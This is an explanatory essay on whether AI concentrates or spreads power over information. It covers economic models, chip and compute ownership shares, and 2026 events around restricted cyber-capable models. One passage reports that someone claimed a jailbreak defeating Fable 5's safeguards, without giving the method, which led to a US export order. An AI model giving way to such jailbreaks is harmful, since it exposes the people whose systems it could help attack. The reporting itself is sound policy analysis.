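# Does AI concentrate power over information or spread it, and what can international institutions do?

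## What informational power is and why AI might concentrate or spread it

Informational power is the ability to know what others do not, to shape what others believe, or to decide who may use the tools for doing either. Governments, churches, newspapers, banks and telephone companies have all held some of it. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change who holds it, because AI systems can search records, write and answer questions on a scale that no human staff could match, and only organisations with very large computers can build the strongest systems.

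In October 2018 the Centre for Policy Research at United Nations University, a think tank within the UN system, opened an online platform for debate on AI and global governance. Cockayne and Pauwels (2018) introduced it in *AI & Global Governance* by asking whether the multilateral system, meaning cooperation among states under shared rules, would survive AI. They wrote that AI "may concentrate power over information in the hands of a few" or may empower the many. They expected either outcome to affect trust in national institutions, among states and in the international order. The United Nations (2018) reported that at a seminar that December, Pauwels described a deficit of trust in AI that could widen if governance fell behind invention.

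Cockayne and Pauwels do not explain why trust is at stake on both paths, but both can plausibly weaken it. A ministry that relies on a foreign company's AI cannot easily check what the system records or leaves out, so concentration gives outsiders reason to be suspicious. If everyone has the same tools, anyone can forge a minister's voice, and people have less reason to believe a genuine recording.

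### Three forms of informational power

The power to know comes from holding information that someone else lacks, as a used-car dealer does after hearing a gearbox slip that the buyer hasn't heard. The power to shape is influence over what other people believe and how they interpret it. A newspaper editor has it when choosing the front-page story, even if every rival paper has the same facts. The power to withhold is the ability to deny access, as a telephone company can by refusing a customer a line or cutting one off, even if it never listens to a call. With AI, the power to know might belong to an insurer whose software finds a pattern in millions of claims, the power to shape to a company that decides how its chatbot answers questions about an election, and the power to withhold to a provider that closes a customer's account.

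*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It divides power in society into five kinds, two of them informational. Epistemic power is control of raw data and information systems, which brings influence over what passes for fact. Narrative power is influence over how people interpret those facts and what they do about them. The two roughly match the power to know and the power to shape, although deciding what passes for fact also shapes belief. In the paper's framework, citizens get epistemic power from their expertise and open-source knowledge, the state from official statistics and research funding, and companies from proprietary data and algorithms. The paper treats epistemic power as a source of the other kinds, because whoever holds the data also gains an advantage in markets, in setting political agendas and in choosing military targets.

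Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make a more contestable proposal, which is to count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and companies. The map works without a fourth actor. A bank's fraud detector may freeze an account without human review, but the bank chose the software and can replace it. They would answer that replacement becomes very hard once staff and procedures depend on a system. That is true, but a payroll department is hard to replace for the same reason, and we don't count it as an actor separate from the company.

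Their scheme places "information gatekeeping" under companies' epistemic power, but research on sanctions offers a good reason to treat the power to withhold separately. Large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two things a state can do when it has legal authority over such a hub. It can make the hub's operator hand over information about its users, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also order the operator to shut out an adversary, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

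A hub gives a state the power to know or to withhold only if domestic institutions let the state compel the hub's operator. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, as long as they agreed, could both watch and exclude others in financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could make companies supply information even without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off from the network. Farrell and Newman were arguing against scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected several hubs to compete and the gaps between states to narrow gradually.

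### The argument for concentration

AI might concentrate informational power partly because a company pays a huge sum once to train a large model, then little to serve each additional customer. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs to recover $10 from each, while a company with one million needs to recover $1,000. The larger company can undercut the smaller one or spend the difference on its next model. In introducing a symposium on AI and power, the online law and policy forum Just Security described a small group of countries and corporations that control the infrastructure, hardware and data needed for advanced models.

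Pooled data adds to the advantage. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that a government that ignores privacy and puts all the information about a billion people into one database will end up with much better algorithms than a society that holds partial information on a million. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) sees the same effect in markets, writing that control of data creates barriers to entry for new firms.

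Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite evidence that model performance follows a power law, which means that error is proportional to the amount of data raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent is −0.1, a thousand times as much data (Harari's billion people against a million) cuts the error in half. That lead is much smaller than the thousandfold difference in data, but it may still be enough to win most of the customers in a market where people can easily switch to the best product.

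Harari's larger claim is about political systems, and he treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships gather both in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process all the information at the centre fast enough to decide well, which in his view helps explain why the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. He argues that machine learning removes that handicap because it works better with more information, so dictators' wish to gather everything in one place "may become their decisive advantage". Harari allows that other technologies might distribute power, such as blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies. He also recalls that early enthusiasts expected the internet to free people from centralised systems.

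In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson connects power to where knowledge is held. No single brain can hold the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business. For most of history, employers and rulers therefore had to share decisions with the people who had that knowledge, which gave those people some power. When the knowledge is in a machine, whoever owns it can copy it and keep it when the worker leaves.

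### The argument for spread

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central control in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay he wrote during a dispute over socialist planning. He argued that the facts a planner would need exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the minds of separate people. These facts include "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who earns a living by using the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in the details that matter.

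However, people cannot decide well on local knowledge alone, and Hayek's answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. For Hayek, the choice between central and dispersed planning depended on whether it is easier to give one authority everyone's knowledge or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans to those of others. AI makes both easier. Harari's argument is about the first, and the argument that AI spreads power is about the second.

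As computing technology gets cheaper, as happened with personal computers and mobile phones, AI might spread informational power by letting people who could never have hired a lawyer or a statistician consult a machine instead. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, gives the example of a restaurant owner who can forecast demand and manage stock in ways that used to require a large company's resources. It also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it in an innovation challenge. Goldfarb also points to the speed of adoption. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI.

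A trained model is a file that can be copied, which also helps spread power. If its maker releases it as an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without asking permission. In Goldfarb's account, the spread of power depends on this sort of competition and on regulators who permit it. He does not assume that spread is always good, since the tools that help the restaurant owner can also lower the barriers to cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns.

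### When local knowledge moves to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a model of this dispute in which a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés in a chain, must settle who owns the shops and ovens. No contract can cover every eventuality, so ownership affects how much effort each of them makes. A manager who owns her ovens has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes than one who owns nothing, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain.

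Two numbers decide which arrangement produces more. The first, λ, is 1 or greater, and it multiplies the value of a manager's effort when headquarters directs both shops together. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1, and it is the fraction of that value (before the multiplication) that the manager could realise alone. The model shares out the gains according to what each party adds to every possible partnership. Part of the manager's incentive is the same under either arrangement. The part that differs has weight λ/6 if headquarters owns the shops, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more when

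λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could realise half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5 for central ownership to be better. If she could realise none of it alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the shops, so central ownership can be better even below the threshold.

Hayek's point becomes the assumption that local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head. An oven is then worthless to headquarters without the manager who knows how to use it, so the gain from pooling the shops disappears from the bargain and local ownership always produces more. AI weakens this assumption by turning what people know into records that a company can move, such as sales data, transcripts and the habits of expert staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose analysts in Arkansas can learn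 from till data what only a local shopkeeper once knew, such as a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Once knowledge can be moved, the inequality applies again, and decisions move to the centre only where the local units depend heavily on one another and can do little by themselves.

A headquarters must also be able to digest what it receives. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them at a time, the condition becomes

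λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle twenty of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort about sixfold. If AI lets it handle all hundred, a multiplier of about 1.2 is enough. The formula assumes that all the cafés are alike and that coordination helps each of them equally, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption.

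Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that keep decisions local. Some signals, such as a customer's expression, reach only the person in the room. Rare cases leave little data to learn from, a distant controller may react too slowly, and the law may require a human on the spot. The economist Sebastián Galiani goes further in *AI at Your Side*, arguing that much economic knowledge comes into being only when someone acts, as when an engineer improvises a substitute for a missing part, so no database can hold it beforehand. Goldfarb objects that AI can also move knowledge outward from the centre. In a franchise, much of the unwritten skill, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, sits at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI makes that skill portable, the manager may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward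 in this way, but expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever coordination matters a great deal.

The early evidence leans toward concentration. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields installed a computer system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples, and the chain's co-founder said that managers were there to execute the plan. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. But this evidence comes from one country and mostly one trade, and it concerns ordinary information technology rather than AI. Cheaper transport or lenient merger policy could also have produced bigger chains.

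### Use, ownership and control

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a sign of centralisation, because one person would decide everything in the company. Goldfarb reads the same prediction as radical decentralisation, because a lone individual could compete with a corporation. Both readings are sound, because one is about control within a company and the other is about competition between companies.

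Whether AI has concentrated or spread power depends on whether we look at use, ownership or control. Use is how many people can benefit from a system. Ownership is who holds the computers, the data and the trained model. Control is who can change what the system does or refuse it to others. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in a district of a thousand farmers, only ten can pay for an agronomist, and they have four to choose from. A foreign company then offers free advice by telephone, nearly everyone uses it, and the agronomists close their offices. Use has risen from ten farmers to almost a thousand, but ownership of the expertise has moved from four local people to one company abroad. That company also has control, because it can change the advice or end the service.

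Goldfarb's examples fit this pattern. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, give millions of small sellers tools for payments and logistics. The sellers make their own business decisions, but the platform writes the rules and can close a shop. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) draws the distinction more abstractly, between the information a society needs for its decisions, which is almost always spread through the population, and the processing of that information, which can be anything from fully central to fully dispersed. Broad empowerment therefore requires that people and countries can check a system, adapt it and switch away from it, as well as use it.

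Hayek distrusted state planning and relied on markets to keep decisions dispersed. Acemoglu argues that if private companies are now centralising decisions, regulation may be needed to keep them dispersed. But a national regulator has little power over a company or data centre in another country.

### What international bodies can do

A multilateral institution is a body through which three or more states act under agreed rules. It can bring governments together, often with companies and campaigners. It can assess evidence, as the UN's climate panel does. An article from United Nations University describes that panel's work as the foundation for policies that culminated in the Paris Agreement. A multilateral institution can also collect money from richer members and spend it in poorer ones, and set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for communications networks.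 It can host treaties and the talks that lead to them. For example, states have debated autonomous weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional arms. But it cannot take a model or a data centre from its owner. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that even where companies and civil society take part, states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up, and that their agreements are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

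Resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, belong in that category. The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations, but its resolutions do not bind states, apart from decisions on the UN's internal affairs such as the budget. A government can vote for a resolution on AI and then ignore it without breaking any law. The Assembly can still create its own bodies, as it did with its scientific panel on AI. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. In 2018, Cockayne and Pauwels counted at least four of those five that had already put AI at the centre of their grand strategies.

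## Who owns the computers and trains the leading models

International bodies cannot take a data centre or a model from its owner, so it matters a lot who the owners are. Training a model is the last step in a long supply chain. A chip designer sends its designs to a factory, which makes the chips using another company's machines. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres, and a developer uses them to train a model.

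### From chip-making machines to models

Chip factories print circuits on silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that print with it, as Reuters reported in *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). ASML shipped 48 of these machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It has about 83% of the market for chip-printing machines of all kinds.

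One of its customers is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or maker of chips to other companies' designs. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers simple chips as well as advanced ones. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though an expansion of its production in the United States began operating in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

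Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, lists ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as each having 80% or more of the world market at their own step in the chip supply chain. But Stanford HAI attributes a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, or compute, to Nvidia. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and a count of Nvidia's market can leave those chips out. AI chips also need special high-speed memory, whose leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

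Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61% was slightly less than the 63% reported for a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These shares cover business computing in general. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and that concentration has increased. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

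Few others could match what these companies spend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world economic output, and it takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

The developers are at the end of the chain. Stanford HAI counted 19 notable models released by OpenAI in 2025, 12 by Google and 11 by the Chinese company Alibaba. A model is "notable" if Epoch AI's staff judge that it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations. A small research model therefore counts as much as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

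### Shares by country

The UN panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the compute in the 500 largest known clusters (groups of chips that work together), China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms produced 91% of all these models. Stanford HAI counted 50 models for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, using Epoch AI's list as it stood in February 2026. The panel's totals are probably higher because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list.

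The 75% and 15% cluster figures, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025, come from an incomplete list. It covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website built on the same data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The list records each cluster's location, but its owner or users may be in another country. American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and those chips don't count toward China's share.

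Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures ownership instead, and puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) into China by then, about a third of all Chinese compute, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's share is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but the United States leads on every measure.

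### A concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It is close to 0 if a market has a great many tiny participants and 10,000 if one participant has everything. For the UN panel's compute figures, the two largest shares give

75² + 15² = 5,625 + 225 = 5,850.

The other 10% adds almost nothing to the index if many countries share it and 100 (10²) if one country has it all, so the index is between 5,850 and 5,950. Of the 107 notable models, 55.1% were American, 32.7% Chinese and 12.1% from elsewhere, which gives an index between 4,110 and 4,260. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

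Counting by company gives much lower numbers. Google owned about 25% of AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about 10%, which leaves 36 points of the 71% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three are equal in size, the index is

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157,

plus a little for the smaller owners. An unequal split would raise it, but hardly above 1,600. Stanford's counts of notable models by organisation give only about 900.

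The index by country is higher because it adds the shares of companies in the same country before squaring them. Two companies with 20% each contribute 800 to the index by company (20² + 20²), but if both are American, they contribute 1,600 to the index by country (40²). The index by company is useful for questions about prices, since a customer who dislikes Google's prices can go to Amazon. Switching doesn't protect a government that fears American sanctions, because the US government can give orders to both companies, so the index by country is the better guide to the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described.

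Earlier in the supply chain, even the index by company is very high. TSMC's 72.5% share alone contributes 5,256, and ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines scores the full 10,000. A customer can choose among three big clouds, but all three depend on the same foundry and the same machine maker. The foundry is Taiwanese and the machine maker is Dutch, so the United States doesn't have every chokepoint on its own territory.

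### From computers to informational power

ASML and TSMC can withhold what they make, and their governments may be able to force them to. But a company doesn't learn what people will ask a chatbot by making chips, and it has no say in the answers. Most of the power to know and the power to shape comes later, when a developer trains a model.

The developer chooses the training data, and with it the languages and points of view the model handles well. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN panel found that developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them, though over 1,000 have the digital and social foundations for inclusion. The developer also decides which requests the model should refuse, how much risk is acceptable before release, and who gets access and when. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable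 text than in English, so speakers of those languages may get a weaker and less safe model.

The developer also knows most about what the model can do, since it tests the model before anyone outside sees it. According to the panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods. Outsiders have less information than they used to. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025 and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models or of the datasets used to train them.

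Developers don't need to own computers to train leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, while Oracle owns AI chips mainly to rent them out. OpenAI released more notable models than anyone else in 2025 while using perhaps 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total. Much of the rest serves other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

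Renting computers leaves a developer exposed, because the owner can raise the price or refuse to renew, and some owners are also competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents from Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave, so losing one supplier would hurt it but probably not stop it. A small developer with far less revenue and only one supplier is much more vulnerable to losing access.

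### Scale against competition and cheaper training

A developer with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers, whose payments buy more chips. Anthropic's revenue, expressed as a yearly rate, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company was soon signing contracts for several more gigawatts of data centres. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. After n years their share is

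20% × (4/3)ⁿ,

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration. Growth on that scale could not continue for long unless AI made the whole economy grow far faster.

Price competition should weaken the leaders' hold, but demand for AI chips has grown even faster than supply and pushed prices up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the computing power of Google's own chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip still rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Competition between Google and Nvidia also does little to reduce other countries' dependence on the United States, because both companies are American.

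China is the main exception, since it is trying to build its own supply chain. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power there, partly because tighter American export controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

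Cheaper training is a better argument for spread. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4. Its makers relied on carefully selected and cleaned training data. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several tests. On a 2025 mathematics exam, though, Olmo scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many answers wrong.

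The largest companies can also use the techniques that make training cheaper, and they have far more chips. Cheaper training therefore lets more organisations reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the leaders. Open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by some months. That delay may not matter to a hospital that needs to summarise patient notes, but it could matter a great deal to an intelligence agency looking for flaws in a rival's software.

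### National data centres

Many governments have responded by backing data centres at home. Epoch AI lists a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, that would have the computing power of very roughly 20 million H100s, about as much as the entire world had bought by the end of 2025. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. In Saudi Arabia, the company Humain plans to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips with the computing power of roughly 45,000 H100s, under 1% of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

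Whether such a centre changes who is in control depends on what would still work a month after every foreign supplier left. The building and power supply would remain, and local courts would have a stronger claim over data stored there than over data abroad. Chips the country owned outright should keep running, but it might get no spare parts or newer chips, and chip supply is growing so quickly that the centre would soon be small compared with those elsewhere. Cloud software that depends on a foreign company's updates and licences would run into problems much sooner. A closed model that runs on its maker's servers could stop the same day, while an open-weight model already on local machines would keep working.

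A national data centre therefore gives a country some control, mostly the ability to keep using the systems it already has. It gives much less if foreign companies operate the machines, and it gives the country no say over how a foreign developer trains its next model. The UN panel similarly warns that countries relying on foreign models and clouds may gain access while losing practical control over standards, safeguards and local fit. A country whose engineers know how to adapt an open-weight model can recover some of that control.

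The centres now planned may not change the national shares much either. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 the United States will have more than two thirds of the world's AI compute, China about 15%, Europe about 5%, and all other countries together about 11%. The UN panel suggests that countries may have to form coalitions to pool the data, money, chips, energy and skilled people that a leading model needs, perhaps with help from the AI fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. A coalition could share the cost of training its own model, but it would still have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia or another company that depends on TSMC.

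## Who could use the strongest models in 2026, and who learned what they found

A country that cannot train a leading model can still rent one, but only while the company that owns it and that company's government allow it. In 2026 some of the strongest models could also find weaknesses in software and encryption, so whoever could use them learned about weaknesses in other people's systems as well as their own.

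### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, limited its new model Mythos to partners it chose. Mythos had identified thousands of vulnerabilities, mistakes in software that can let an intruder in. About 200 organisations received a preview version under this programme, Project Glasswing, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. They included the US government, the network equipment maker Cisco, and Dragos, a company that protects industrial plants from hackers. Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that Canada's government got access in early June.

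Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for wide release. Software makers can use the model to find and repair flaws in their products, but attackers can use it to find and exploit the same flaws. If both get the model on the same day, the attackers have the advantage, because they need only one unrepaired flaw, while the defenders have to find and repair them all. Giving the makers of widely used software a head start can protect even people who have never heard of the programme. When Cisco repairs a flaw in a router, for example, a clinic in Nairobi that owns one gets the repair with its next update.

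The clinic gets much less help with software that no partner makes. Suppose a local contractor wrote the clinic's patient database fifteen years ago. No partner has the code or any reason to look at it, and the clinic cannot run Mythos on it. If a partner finds a flaw in another product the clinic uses, the clinic cannot learn of it until the maker publishes a repair. Two hundred places would barely cover one agency in each of the UN's 193 member states, even if no companies had places.

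OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 others had published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, so they had a commercial reason to issue the warning. But if it was right, most of the world's hospitals needed help sooner than chosen partners could provide it.

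### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it suitable for the public. The next day a well-known figure claimed on the social network X to have defeated those safeguards, using a method known as a jailbreak (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone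 that evening, including Americans. Customers of many nationalities shared one cloud service, and cloud accounts typically record a payment card but not a passport. Stanciuc describes enforcing a nationality rule on the service as impractical.

The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

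The government had a better case than that reply suggests. Anthropic had held Mythos back as too dangerous, so Fable's safety depended on its safeguards. The company also admitted that it did not expect perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find one that worked very broadly. A regulator might reasonably want to act before that happened. But this argument was not in the letter, and a customer in another country could not tell whether the danger was serious or the government had overreacted. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a law with a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts.

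Stanciuc reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Earlier controls covered chips and other hardware. It is a clear case of the chokepoint effect. The United States had no legal means of shutting other states out of the internet, but export-control law let it shut them out of these AI models in one evening.

Fable also gave its maker, Anthropic, access to more information. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy hurt its relations with customers. A foreign ministry that used Fable therefore left a month of its questions and documents with an American company, and an American court might be able to demand them.

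Some organisations kept the older Mythos preview throughout, and two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they still had it. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, which may explain why some organisations kept the preview. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to Constantin, who concluded that the export rule decided who kept the model, regardless of merit. ENISA helps 27 countries defend their networks, which is much the same purpose as Glasswing's.

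In Canada, where the government had received Mythos only days before, the order set off a debate about depending on American technology. Rieger reports calls for middle powers to guarantee their access to foreign frontier models. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere would gain if customers turned away from American suppliers, but the risk was already clear to a government that had just lost a tool it was planning to use.

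Access returned in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) describes these partners as a group of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

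Anthropic said afterwards that the industry needed a consistent way to assess and fix such problems, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A consistent method would help foreign customers a little, because they could predict what might trigger the next order, but it would not give them a say in the decision. The company and the Commerce Department settled the dispute between themselves, and American organisations were the first to get a model back.

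### The unpublished encryption findings

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a shortcut, every system that relies on that problem becomes weaker at once. A software maker can usually fix a flaw in one product with an update, but a broken encryption method has to be replaced everywhere it is used.

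Engineers were already planning to replace much of the encryption now in use because a large enough quantum computer could break it. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued standards for the replacement, called post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their encryption upgrades immediately. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the advice followed private warnings from AI companies. The NSA did not say which encryption methods were affected. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and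 widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster upgrade. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, years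 earlier than planned.

The secret had lasted for months. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks between the companies and the government began in the summer, and that Google had also warned the government, though to a lesser extent. According to the article, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and build on it.

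On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause research into encryption. This does not quite contradict VandeHei, who attributes the request to the administration as a whole, so another office could have made it. The companies' joint statement mentions no pause, but it cites an argument against slowing research, which suggests that someone had proposed it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the talks were private.

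VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive, which it may well be. Foreign customers at least knew that Fable 5 had gone in June, but nobody abroad can object to losing a model they have never heard of.

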